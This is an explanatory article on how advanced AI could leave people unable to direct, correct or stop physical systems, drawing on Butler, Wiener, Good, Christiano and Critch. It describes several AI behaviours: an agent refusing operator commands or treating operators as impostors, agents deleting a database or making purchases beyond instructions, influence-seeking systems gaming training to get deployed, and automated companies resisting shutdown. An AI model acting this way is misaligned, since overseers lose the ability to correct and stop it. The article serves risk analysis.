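# Loss of Human Control over Physical Systems as a Risk from Advanced AI

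## What does it mean to lose control of part of the physical world?

Some researchers fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could leave people unable to direct, correct or stop physical systems they depend on, such as power grids, factories, vehicles, weapons and robots. This concern is part of a wider debate about "loss of control" over AI, a phrase that has moved from research papers into law. California's Senate Bill 53 includes it among the incidents that AI developers should report, and the European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI includes it among the risks they have to assess (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025). Expert opinion on its likelihood "varies greatly", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Some of this disagreement is probably about the definition, because people use the phrase for quite different things.

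### One pumping station, run three ways

A physical system is equipment that acts on matter or energy, together with the software that runs it. One example is a station that pumps drinking water from a treatment works to a tank on a hill. At first, staff run the station by hand. An operator reads the tank's level on a gauge, decides that it is falling too fast, starts a pump, and checks an hour later whether the level has risen. Control here is a loop of sensing, deciding, acting and checking. The gauge is a sensor, and the pump motor and valves are actuators, parts that turn a signal into physical action.

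Later the utility installs fixed automation. A small computer starts the pump when the tank drops below two metres and stops it at four. Anyone who reads this rule can predict what the station will do tonight. The computers, sensors and actuators that run a plant, pipeline or grid this way are called an industrial control system. Staff mostly no longer run the control loop, but they can override it with a switch that disconnects the computer from the pump, or with a backup breaker that cuts the power. The ability to override the loop is separate from running it, so people can stop running it and lose very little control, as long as the override works and somebody knows when to use it.

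In the third version, the utility hands the station to an AI agent, an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, not only by answering questions. Its instructions are to keep the town supplied and the electricity bill low. The agent reads the tank level, the price of power and the weather forecast, works out a pumping schedule, revises it every hour and emails the maintenance contractor when a bearing runs hot. No person wrote the pumping rule it follows at any given hour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by their ability to act, with direct effects on their surroundings and on the systems they connect to.

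Suppose the agent finds that it saves money by letting the tank run almost to its minimum every evening. The town has water and the bill is low, but if a warehouse catches fire one night, there is no reserve for the fire hoses. This kind of difference between what an AI system pursues and what the people responsible for it want is called misalignment. It is distinct from loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) points out that people might still control a misaligned system through sufficient safety measures. If an operator notices the shrinking reserve and throws the switch, the station is under control even though the agent is misaligned.

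It is less clear whether the reverse can happen. Uuk and colleagues hold that a perfectly aligned system stays controllable. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI that understands its operators' objectives better than they do and refuses an order because obeying would make the plant unsafe. For example, staff might tell an agent to open a valve, and the agent might leave it shut because it calculates that the main would burst. The agent may well be right, but the staff have still lost the power to direct their station. The two positions are compatible only if remaining correctable by staff is one of the objectives that the developers intended and the agent learned, which is a demanding definition of "aligned".

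### Where the loop can break

Barrett and colleagues borrow their account of control from safety engineering, where analysts treat a plant and its operators as one structure. A controller (here, the staff) sends commands through an actuator to a controlled process (here, the station with the agent inside it) and learns the result through a sensor. The controller chooses commands using a process model, which for a human is their understanding of how the process behaves. Control can fail in four ways: the controller omits a needed command, gives one it should not, gives one at the wrong time, or applies one for the wrong length of time. Barrett and colleagues expect the last two, both failures of timing, to be especially hard to overcome, because an AI system can process information and act much faster than the person supervising it.

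Each part of the loop can fail in its own way. The process model fails if staff believe that the agent protects the fire reserve because it did so in every test, but no test included an evening with expensive power. The sensor fails if the only report of the tank level comes from the agent. The link to the actuator fails if the agent can reject a genuine command by treating the operator as an impostor. The controller can fail even when every other part works, if staff see that they should take the agent offline but choose not to because the town has come to depend on it.

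A control structure can also become inadequate long before anything goes wrong. Barrett and colleagues take this point from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who found that organisations grow complacent when no accidents happen and that operators' understanding of a plant falls behind as the plant changes. At the station, for example, nobody might have thrown the breaker for six years, and the only two people who know the manual starting sequence might have retired. The town would then discover that it had lost its override only when it needed to use it.

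This analysis identifies where control loops could break, but it doesn't estimate how often they do. Barrett and colleagues analysed one simple arrangement, in which a human controller supervises a process that contains an AI, and tried the method on an invented case of an intelligence agency monitoring chat messages. They leave open whether the method would work for AI far more capable than people.

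### What the published definitions include

The first edition of the Singapore Consensus (2025), as quoted by Stix and colleagues, defined loss of control as a situation in which advanced AI systems come to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". Uuk and colleagues describe two routes to it, taken from the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. People may passively cede control by delegating important decisions that then become too complex or opaque to oversee, or AI systems may actively circumvent or oppose human oversight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states the recovery condition more concretely, requiring that regaining control be "extremely costly or impossible". This covers both permanent losses and those that can be reversed at extreme cost, as when a town gets its water supply back.

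The European Code of Practice defines loss of control more broadly, as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and does not mention recovery. Stix and colleagues show how this omission changes which incidents count. A coding agent wiped a company's production database after being told to change nothing, and an OpenAI agent bought something after its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Read literally, the European wording covers both cases, because the users could not reliably direct the agents at that moment. The "no clear path" wording excludes them because the users easily regained control. Whether loss of control has already happened therefore depends on the definition used.

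Another way to sort the routes is by intent. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates adversarial loss, in which an AI system intends to undermine human control, from accidental loss. Accidental loss includes cases where a society depends on AI for so long that it loses its own skills and its control over infrastructure, and cases where groups of AI systems compete for energy or money faster than anyone can intervene. This division is useful for physical systems because it allows for a serious loss in which no AI system has a goal that its owners would object to.

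Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that most of this literature discusses loss of control without first establishing what control is. They argue that engineering definitions are inadequate because people control many things that nobody engineered. A government or a schoolteacher, for example, can be in control without using any physical controls. They propose that being in control means being able to set plausibly attainable goals that would not come about anyway, and reliably achieve them. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it would happen anyway. Whoever sets the goals needs a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, and the goals of the various parts must agree well enough with the goal of the whole. Control also requires enough capacity to counter whatever disturbances the surroundings produce, which the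 cyberneticist Ross Ashby called requisite variety.

They illustrate that last condition with a thermostat meant to hold an office within two degrees of 20°C. It fails if the heater is too weak for a blizzard or if it reads the temperature only once a year. Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do in operation, a distinction that applies well to human overrides. One engineer with authority to take over any of forty pumping stations might manage to take over only two on a bad night.

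Control is always relative to who holds it and at what level of the system. The utility's managers may be fully in control of costs while the operators have lost control of the pumps, and the town may have lost control of both. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. An agent that floods the night shift with ten thousand alarms can leave the staff unable to run the station without taking over any of it.

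This definition is broad. Chin and colleagues accept that losses of control in their sense have existed for a long time, and their examples range from lethal weapons to an airline chatbot that issued discounts against company policy. The definition also allows that people could keep control of what they care about without directly controlling any AI system, so a town with a perfectly reliable water supply might count as in control even if nobody could command the agent that provides it. But if the town changed its mind about what it wanted, it could not direct the agent to do something different. For judging the danger, it is more useful to apply the stricter definition, under which people have lost control of a system when they can no longer direct, correct or stop it and have no clear way to regain that power.

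### Severity, persistence and twelve scenarios

*Signals in the Noise* (2026) recounts that early writing on AI safety treated loss of control as all-or-nothing. Newer work treats it as a matter of degree. In the most systematic attempt to measure it, Stix and colleagues grade events by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). A "Deviation" does limited harm and is easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and has the highest possible severity; their example is human extinction.

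They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four official definitions of loss of control. Twelve of these were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. On this scale, eight of the twelve were Bounded, four were Strict and none was a Deviation.

| Outcome in the scenario | Estimated damage | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of an AI steal from financial systems | $3 billion | The scenario's own "billions" |
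| An email assistant leaves people anxious and distrustful | $6.3 billion a year | Medical cost of one extra percentage point of anxiety disorders among US adults |
| AIs that manage electricity grids lock people out | $2.26 trillion | 5–15% of US and EU demand unmet for three months |
| A military AI misreads Chinese manoeuvres | $5.5 trillion | Forecasts for a conflict over Taiwan |
| A security AI locks administrators out of hospitals and ports | $13.3 trillion | Hurricanes Sandy and Maria, scaled up to the whole US |
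| An AI helps terrorists release biological weapons | $14.4 trillion | Cost of COVID-19 |
| People shut down an automated web of production | $16.7 trillion | Fall in world output, 1929–1932 |
| An AI releases a lethal virus | $120 trillion | Deaths of 25–35% of humanity |
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion | Average of two valuations of everything lost |

Stix and colleagues set the line between Deviation and Bounded at about $1.4 billion, a threshold they adapted from a United States government assessment of national risks. None of the concrete scenarios they found fell below it, so they infer that the term "loss of control" does not cover smaller events, including the misbehavior of today's AI agents. This inference is weaker than it looks because they gathered works about the implications of future AI, which seldom describe small accidents, such as a burst pipe, in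 detail.

Stix and colleagues could not put a separate dollar figure on persistence, so they used the same figure for both axes of the plot, reasoning that harms that are harder to stop also cost more. Every point therefore has equal scores for severity and persistence, and the second axis adds no information. The scale is also logarithmic, from 0 to 100. Under their formula, the virus that kills about a third of humanity scores between 95 and 96, less than five points below extinction.

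Such a plot has no place for a case that matters a good deal for physical systems, in which the agent runs the pumping station flawlessly but nobody can remove it. The loss of control is as persistent as it could be, yet it has so far done no damage. Stix and colleagues recognise this problem in their text, where they call loss of control a "creeping problem" in which control may be gone well before any damage appears. They also exclude human disempowerment as too uncertain, which leaves out gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people.

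### An accident, a lasting loss, and control of everything

Other industries use the same phrase for much briefer events. In aviation it can mean an aircraft leaving its intended flight path, and in motoring it can mean a skid. By that standard, the town loses control of the station whenever the tank overflows. If an operator then throws the switch, drains the excess and corrects the setting, the overflow was an accident. The loss is lasting if the switch does nothing, or if it works but no one can supply the town without the agent, because the town can no longer respond to the next mistake. An accident can still do far more harm than a lasting loss. A chemical release that is over in an hour may kill hundreds, while a town could live for years with an agent it cannot remove.

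The number of systems lost also matters. A town that loses one station can bring in tankers, borrow engineers and build another, because people still control the roads, power and factories needed to do so. Losing many systems together is worse than the sum of the single losses, because each system is needed to help recover the others. An argument that AI could escape control at one plant therefore needs further steps to support the conclusion that humanity could lose control of its future.

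### The argument in four premises

Writers on this subject start from different fears, but the general argument has a common form:

1. AI systems operate physical systems, or can reach them.
2. The behaviour of those AI systems can depart from what people want.
3. When it does, people cannot correct it in time.
4. The resulting loss lasts, or spreads to other systems.

If all four hold for the same equipment at the same time, people lose control of it in the strict sense. Each can be false while the others are true, so a critic needs to refute only one.

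Someone who denies the first claim, that an AI agent can reach the physical controls, can point to a station where the agent only gives advice and a person works every switch. But ruling out reach is harder than it sounds, since an agent with only an email account can still ask a contractor to close a valve.

An ordinary malfunction is enough to satisfy the second premise without any misalignment, and Stix and colleagues think malfunctions would occasionally occur even if researchers solved alignment completely. Uuk and colleagues examined the more alarming version, in which an AI system works against its overseers, by reviewing 19 studies of eight properties, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. They judged the case for loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the quality of the evidence, not a probability. No study scored highly on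 whether its results would carry over from the laboratory to real use, and the models dated from mid-2025 or earlier, so the verdict is of little use for judging the stronger systems that followed. The review did not cover the passive route.

Whether the third premise holds depends largely on the equipment. If a tank holds a ten-hour supply of water, staff have ten hours to notice a problem and act, but a passenger in a fast-moving vehicle has only a second or two. A critic can accept that AI will misbehave and still expect switches, alarms and trained people to catch it.

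The fourth premise is that people would fail to recover control. Without it, a loss of control could be a temporary disruption rather than a catastrophe, yet advocates sometimes pass over it. Stix and colleagues argue that society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could acquire, enough access and ability that a malfunction could trigger a loss of control. They consider it very likely that society would then face such a threat eventually, and their recommendations include tight limits on what AI systems have permission to do. Some malfunction is indeed close to certain given enough time. But if staff can reverse it within days, it is only an accident, so the argument still needs reasons to think that recovery would fail.

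The four premises are logically distinct, but in practice they are correlated. A utility that gives its agent more equipment to run (which bears on the first premise) is also likely to employ fewer people who could take over (the third) and to install the same agent at its other stations (the fourth). Multiplying the four probabilities as if they were independent would therefore tend to understate the risk.

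## Who first argued that machines could escape human control?

The last of the four premises, that people would fail to regain control, is the oldest. The English writer Samuel Butler argued for it in 1863, with steam engines in mind. The mathematician Norbert Wiener made the point about time almost a century later.

### Butler on machines that people cannot do without

On 13 June 1863, *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter by Samuel Butler titled *Darwin Among the Machines*, which he signed with the pseudonym "Cellarius". *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about machines and evolution, records that Butler had obtained Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after reaching the colony.

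Butler applied Darwin's theory of evolution to machines. He argued that machines evolve because people keep the ones that serve them well and improve on them, and that they evolve far faster than animals do. He also noted that more and more people spent their working lives tending machines. Butler concluded that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world" and would keep people much as people keep horses and dogs. He expected machines to treat people kindly, since they would still need people to build, fuel and repair them.

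Butler ends the letter by calling on his readers to destroy every machine at once. If they answer that this is impossible, he says, then "the mischief is already done" and people are already slaves.

Dependence on machines proves less than Butler claims. A town that cannot live without its pumps can still decide every day what they do. People who depend on machines cannot give them all up, but they can still direct, correct or stop any particular one. Giving them up is the last resort, though, so if a machine stopped responding to all lesser corrections, a town that depended on it would have no way left to control it.

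Butler reworked the letter for his novel *Erewhon* (1872), about a country that has destroyed its machines. The treatise that persuaded its people to do so fills several chapters. *The Book of the Machines* warns about the speed at which machines are changing, rather than about any existing machine, and urges people to check that change "while we can still check it". *The Machines*, which continues the treatise, explains why they might not. Anyone who neglects machinery falls behind rivals who don't, so each person has a motive to carry on even if everyone would be better off stopping. Giving up machines also becomes more harmful with time. Steam power has allowed the population to grow, and taking it away suddenly would be like doubling the number of people without growing any more food.

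The best example in the treatise's last chapter is a train driver. He can stop the engine whenever he likes, but he will only choose to do so at stations that other people have chosen, or when something blocks the line. The brake works perfectly, but whether anyone uses it depends on who pays the driver and what they expect.

Butler also presented the opposing case, through a second Erewhonian author who replies that machines are just extra limbs. A spade lengthens the forearm, and a train is a "seven-leagued foot" that five hundred people can share. On this view, a machine can no more escape its user than a leg can. The argument fits a spade very well and a steam engine fairly well, because each does what its user directs, but it fits a machine that works out its own course of action much less well.

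### Turing's machine at its typewriter

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the theoretical groundwork for computing, took up Butler's conclusion in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. He asked listeners to assume that machines could learn to think. Once they started, he expected them to need little time "to outstrip our feeble powers", since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that people should therefore expect the machines "to take control" at some stage, as *Erewhon* describes.

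Turing's "therefore" leaves out much of the argument. The machine in his talk has no hands or feet. It communicates by typewriter and spends most of its time on chess, Go and possibly bridge. A mechanic looks after it and may return it to an earlier state if it seems to be working incorrectly, which is a rather strong form of human control. Turing doesn't explain how such a machine would come to run anything, or why the mechanic would lose this power. Perhaps he mentioned Butler to fill the gap, since people in *Erewhon* hand over control themselves, but then the machines' superior intelligence would not explain the loss of control.

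### Wiener's argument that speed is enough

Wiener, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had named and largely founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In December 1959 he gave a lecture on automation to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago. The Freethink article *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a newspaper headline about his views, "Machines That Think Held Evil". The headline is misleading, because his argument doesn't depend on a machine being evil or even thinking particularly well.

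*Science* published the lecture in May 1960 as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. Wiener grants that people can probably understand any machine they build eventually. But machines already did many tasks far faster than people, so an operator might understand how a machine had done its task only long after it had finished. By then, even correct criticism could be too late to change anything. Wiener argues that human understanding has to keep pace with the machine's performance to prevent disasters. His example is a driver who sees a wall and reacts, but too late to avoid hitting it.

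Wiener wrote no formula, but his argument amounts to an inequality. People can correct a machine only if:

**time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time to irreversible harm**

The right-hand side covers the time up to the last moment when a correction would still work, which is usually before the harm occurs.

Suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres per second, or 108 km/h, and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to see the wall, decide to brake and press the pedal. In that time the car covers 30 × 1.5 = 45 metres. If the brakes then slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, stopping takes another 30² ÷ (2 × 7), or about 64 metres. The driver needs about 109 metres in all.

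The point of no return is therefore 64 metres in front of the wall. A driver who first sees the wall from 100 metres away will reach that point in (100 − 64) ÷ 30 = 1.2 seconds, but needs 1.5 seconds to react. The driver makes no mistake, brakes as hard as the car allows, and still hits the wall at about 11 metres per second. Doubling the car's speed, without slowing the driver's reactions or making the car more intelligent, raises the total stopping distance from 109 metres to about 347, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

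In a later book, *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener writes that he would hate to ride on the first trial of a self-steering car without a handle for taking over if it headed for a tree. The handle would save a passenger who saw the tree from 150 metres but do very little for one who saw it from 70.

### Having a switch and knowing when to use it

Wiener was at least as worried about missing information as about slow reactions. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, a nervous disorder. The patient's muscles may be sound, but the patient cannot stand up without reliable feedback about where the limbs are. Likewise, an operator may have a working switch but not know that it is time to use it.

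Norbert Wiener gave the everyday example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It fills the warehouses with bottles that nobody will buy, and the owner may be bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner could presumably have switched the factory off in seconds, but took half a year to notice the problem. The factory didn't need to be especially fast, because it only had to make bottles faster than the owner learned they weren't selling. The example suggests that counting the stock every week would have revealed the problem in the first month.

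In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and cannot make it stop, but the sorcerer comes home just in time. Wiener asks what would have happened if the boy had needed to look up the right spell in his master's library. Even though the boy had noticed the problem and knew what he wanted to happen, he could have drowned before he found the spell.

Wiener's most serious case is the war-game machine. He thought it quite likely that governments would use learning machines to decide when to press the button in a nuclear war. Such a machine would have to learn from war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably have wiped out humanity. People write the rules for who wins a war game, and if those rules differ from what the country wants, the machine may secure a "nominal victory on points" while sacrificing national survival. Wiener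 adds in *God and Golem, Inc.* that the machine will consider survival only if its programmers have included it in the definition of victory.

This would now count as a case of misalignment. Wiener feared that people would give a machine the wrong goal and have no time to correct it. People normally try something, look at the result and adjust, which limits the damage from a badly chosen goal because they can change it halfway. If the machine acts too fast for that, or its actions can't be undone, its users need to be sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

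A machine has to be hard to predict as well as fast for this argument to hold. A household circuit breaker acts faster than any person could, but nobody thinks it has escaped human control, because everyone knows what it will do. The same is true of most fast machinery. When a machine is too fast for a person to serve as the safeguard, another machine may do the job instead. Wiener argues in *God and Golem, Inc.* that automatic safeguards work against dangers their designers have understood but are of "very little value" against dangers nobody has recognised.

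### "Nothing comes out that was not put in"

Most of Wiener's contemporaries would have denied that machines could be hard to predict in a way that mattered for human control. His paper opens with their objection that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, so people can always interfere with it and change its course.

His reply relies on a checkers program that Arthur Samuel had written at IBM. The program scored each legal move using a weighted combination of measures, such as how many pieces it had and how freely they could move. It also kept a record of past games. From time to time it stopped playing, calculated which weights would have correlated best with winning, and resumed with those. In Wiener's illustration, three weights might change from 9:4:4 to 10:3:2. Samuel had written the procedure for choosing weights, but he hadn't chosen the new ones. After 10 to 20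 hours of this, the program could beat him.

Wiener accepts that Samuel had, in one sense, built all this into the program. But if Samuel had foreseen every habit it would acquire, he should have beaten it easily, yet for a while he lost to it rather consistently.

Samuel rejected this account of his program and published a refutation in *Science* later in 1960. Burck (1964) reports his view in *Will the computer outwit man?*, an article for *Fortune*. Samuel thought the computer won through memory, accuracy and speed, and used no technique that a person couldn't know. He expected machines to modify their own rules one day and even design other machines, but only after people had shown them how. He argued that showing them would require more understanding than the machines had, so people would remain dominant.

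Samuel partly concedes Wiener's point when he says that the program does an analysis in a few seconds that would take a person years. Someone who needs years to check a move cannot correct it during the game, however well they understand the method.

The rest has aged badly. Samuel allowed one exception to his rule, a machine as complex as the brain, and put the chance of building a reasonable copy at about that of every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck adds an estimate that the parts would cost over $1 quintillion, but the figures in his own article (10 billion neurons, 100 connections each, five cents a neuron and a cent a connection) come to about $10 billion. Engineers didn't have to understand the brain before they could build machines that learn. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) describes how, from 2012, better hardware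 let researchers scale up neural networks, which learn complex functions from large numbers of examples without being shown how to do the task step by step.

Samuel still held his position two decades later. In 1981, commenting on Wiener's early paper *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he called Wiener's later worries an "almost paranoid obsession" and said that events had shown them to be largely unjustified. That was fair for the computers of 1981. Yet he also explained that Wiener had been calm in 1952 partly because he expected computers to remain far simpler than brains, and had not foreseen how complex and fast they would become. By Samuel's own account, then, one of the main reasons for Wiener's early calm no longer applied.

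A better objection to Wiener is that his checkers example confuses the ability to predict and beat a program with the ability to stop it. He says that learning programs "escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. Samuel could no longer predict the program's moves or beat it, but he could have switched it off at any time, and with some instruction and practice he learned to beat it again. An unpredictable machine becomes uncontrollable only if it does something irreversible before anyone can respond, which never happens in a game of checkers.

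### Machines that make more machines

Two later writers described ways in which people might have less and less time to respond. I. J. Good, a British statistician and former Bletchley Park codebreaker, described the first in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

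Most of the risk depends on whether that condition holds, but it is easily left out when Good is quoted. organism.earth's page of his quotations ends the sentence just before it. Good wanted to go ahead, and on the same page he holds that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Wiener had already doubted that anyone could get both intelligence and docility from a machine. He wrote that slaveholders wanted slaves who were both clever and obedient, and that a clever Greek slave must often have ended up managing his Roman master. This is weak evidence about machines because it is an analogy with human slaves, who had every reason to resent their position.

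Good's argument shows that each machine could design a better one, but not how much better or how soon. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the intelligence explosion could be slow, leaving people plenty of time to study each machine before building its successor.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, worried more about machines multiplying than about their intelligence. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay for *Wired* magazine in April 2000, he argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) share a danger that nuclear weapons lack, because robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines might copy themselves and so multiply a single mistake. He also thought that small groups might be able to use these technologies with little more than knowledge, whereas nuclear weapons require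 rare materials and large facilities. He proposed that people give up research into the most dangerous of the new technologies.

Delay is much more dangerous when machines can copy themselves. If their number doubles every day, a response ten days late faces about a thousand times as many copies. Switching off the original no longer helps, and the time needed to respond keeps growing while people prepare. Butler had recognized the importance of self-copying. His letter says that machines remain "entirely dependent upon man" until they can reproduce without help, a day he could hardly imagine. Joy assumed that day was coming, but he had no self-copying robot to point to and relied on forecasts of what engineers would be able to build.

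### What the early writers left unproved

Burden and colleagues describe the ideas of this period as purely speculative, without the formal framework or observations to support such large claims. This is slightly unfair to Wiener, who had a working program as evidence, though it could only move pieces on a board. None of these writers explained how a machine that outthinks people could come to operate a power station against their wishes, and the omission is especially obvious with Turing's typewriter.

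Wiener's inequality is arithmetically sound, but he didn't measure its terms for any real factory. Whether it holds depends partly on what the staff can see and what they have practised, so it can fail at a factory with six months to spare and hold at one with six minutes. Most of his examples also don't involve a lasting loss of control. The bankrupt owner can still turn the factory off, and the sorcerer stops the broom with a few words. Only the nuclear case is irreversible, because of the weapons themselves.

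His machines also never resist being stopped. The broom and the factory carry on because no one has stopped them in time, and they would obey the right command. Later writers developed the idea that a machine with goals of its own might act to prevent people from giving that command.

The claim that the loss would be permanent has the weakest support. *Erewhon* has humanity dying out within six weeks of losing its machines, but Butler made up that figure, and it assumes that every tool and all knowledge of mechanics vanish at once. The Erewhonians in the novel destroyed their machines and survived. Nobody in this group showed how a failure at one factory would spread to the rest, or why survivors of the first failure would not have fixed the fault before the second.

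## Why would people hand physical systems to AI, and why might they be unable to take them back?

Butler expected competition to keep people building machines that they would all be better off without. Several AI researchers have developed this idea into a detailed account of how people could lose control of physical systems without any machine seizing it. Each decision to hand over control makes sense to the person who makes it, but the danger comes from many such decisions together.

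### How a port could lose its crane drivers

Suppose two container ports compete for the same ships. One hands its cranes to an AI agent, which moves more containers an hour than human drivers and needs no shift changes. The port spends 4% of its revenue on a backup crew who can work the cranes by hand if the agent fails, but for two years it doesn't fail. Then the other port, which uses the same agent, dismisses its own backup crew and cuts its prices by 3%. Shipping lines see the lower prices but not the missing crew, so the first port has to do the same or lose ships.

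Once the drivers leave, nobody practises the work and new staff never learn it. The agent stacks containers based on its forecasts and rearranges truck arrivals every few minutes, and eventually supervisors can judge a night's plan only by its results. Going back to human operation would now mean training drivers, laying out the yard again and running slowly for a year while ships went elsewhere.

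Every crane still has a working off switch, but the managers can't run the port without the AI agent and can't afford to stop the port for long. They are in much the same position as Butler's train driver, who is able to brake at any time but in practice stops only where others have decided he should.

Competitive pressure varies a lot between industries. A water utility is usually a local monopoly, so no rival forces it to dismiss its manual crew, though it may still do so to save money. Ports, factories and airlines face more competition.

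Skills may start to disappear before AI takes over the work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) calls this "anticipatory disinvestment". If young people expect AI agents to run port cranes in ten years, few of them will train as crane drivers, and ports will spend their training budgets on software. The resulting shortage of drivers gives ports a reason to automate sooner. This prediction is based on incentives, and the paper offers no measurements of lost manual skill to support it.

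In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had sixteen airline pilots fly a simulator with less and less automation. The pilots still handled the aircraft fairly well, even those who rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. In terms of Wiener's inequality, they could still act, but they had become worse at noticing and deciding. These pilots had all learned to fly by hand, whereas someone who joins the port after the last driver has left will never have learned to do the job manually.

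### Christiano's whimper and bang

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, gave a two-part account of how AI could lead to catastrophe. He doubted that the catastrophe would begin with a malicious machine surprising its makers.

Some goals are easy to measure over a short time, and anyone can pursue them by trying many strategies and keeping whatever works. A police force can use this method to reduce the number of reported crimes, but it can't so easily use it to learn to prevent crime, because discouraging complaints also lowers the count. Machine learning lets people try far more strategies, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between what they can measure and what they want.

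For a while people would notice the gap, choose better measures and forbid the worst abuses. As the systems became more complex, these fixes would become too hard for human reasoning, and people would hand them to machine learning as well, with its own measurable target. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". He doesn't expect a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for some time.

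Most of his examples are institutions, such as companies and legislatures. Donald Hobson gave a physical one in a comment under Christiano's essay. An AI system running a city's traffic lights is given the task of reducing jams, and it learns to send cars round in circles because a moving car doesn't count as part of a jam. Hobson meant this as an objection, since drivers would complain, engineers would correct the target, and a few such embarrassments would slow the use of AI in more serious jobs. That seems right for traffic lights, where the people harmed notice at once. It is less reassuring for the pumping station's fire reserve, because nobody would notice a shortfall until there was a fire.

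The second part of Christiano's argument concerns AI systems that pursue influence for its own sake. Machine learning searches through a huge number of possible ways of behaving and keeps those that score well in training. A system that seeks influence has a reason to score well, because scoring well gets it deployed, so training wouldn't reliably weed it out. Tests for good behaviour might even favour it, if it is better than an honest system at working out what the testers want. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems, but he finds it very plausible that it would happen by default.

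Early on, an influence-seeking system does best by doing its job, because people can shut down one that misbehaves and carry on without it. This changes once society could no longer recover from what Christiano calls a "correlated automation failure", in which many systems fail together because they share a cause, such as the same software. An influence-seeking system then has more to gain from its position after a collapse than from human approval before one. Christiano calls this kind of collapse "going out with a bang" and thinks it would probably start during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems would fail, the disruption would put others into conditions unlike their training, those would fail too, and frightened people would make matters worse.

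Failures with a shared cause can overwhelm human backup far more often than independent failures. Suppose the engineer can rescue only two of the forty pumping stations in a night, and each station's agent fails on one night in a thousand. If the failures are independent, three or more stations fail on the same night about once in 285 years. If all forty run the same software and one flaw stops them all together, the engineer faces forty failed stations about once every 2.7 years. Each station is equally reliable in both cases, so a manager who looked only at one station's record would see no difference.

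Christiano doesn't date the point past which society could not recover, and people living through it would find it hard to detect. He also gives a reason to doubt Hobson's hope that visible failures would slow the handover to AI. If engineers are good at fixing small failures, society may have no medium-sized ones to learn from before a large one.

The second part of this essay does imply a takeover with robot armies, though Carl Shulman, another researcher, complained in the comments that readers could miss them. Christiano agreed that they were important and guessed that a takeover might come about a year after the first stage. Shulman doubted that the in-between stage would last even that long. He thought that people whose AI was still fairly well aligned would use it to undo the damage, and that people who had lost the power to do so would soon lose almost everything. Christiano's median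 expectation was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

### Critch's companies without people

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, describes a scenario with no particular villain, human or machine, in which automated companies form a "production web". It begins with software that helps managers make profitable decisions. The software turns out to be able to manage staff directly, even settling disputes between them, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities start trading mainly with each other, because they can agree deals faster. Manufacturers with robots that can build almost anything join them. Within a few years software and robots have replaced nearly all the workers, who leave with generous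 pay-offs.

The companies keep selling people cheap goods, and their boards can no longer tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time people are sure that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, the plants are too widespread, too well defended and too necessary for anyone to shut down. The companies then gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

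Critch tells the story three times with different details to show that it ends the same way each time. In the second version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In the third, banks automate themselves to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with loose rules boom, and strict ones have to relax theirs or fall behind. Some citizens ask for a shutdown, but their governments find that it would take a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Similarly, shutting down one company, or aligning its software, leaves a gap in the market for the next. Critch therefore looks for ways to reduce the competitive pressure.

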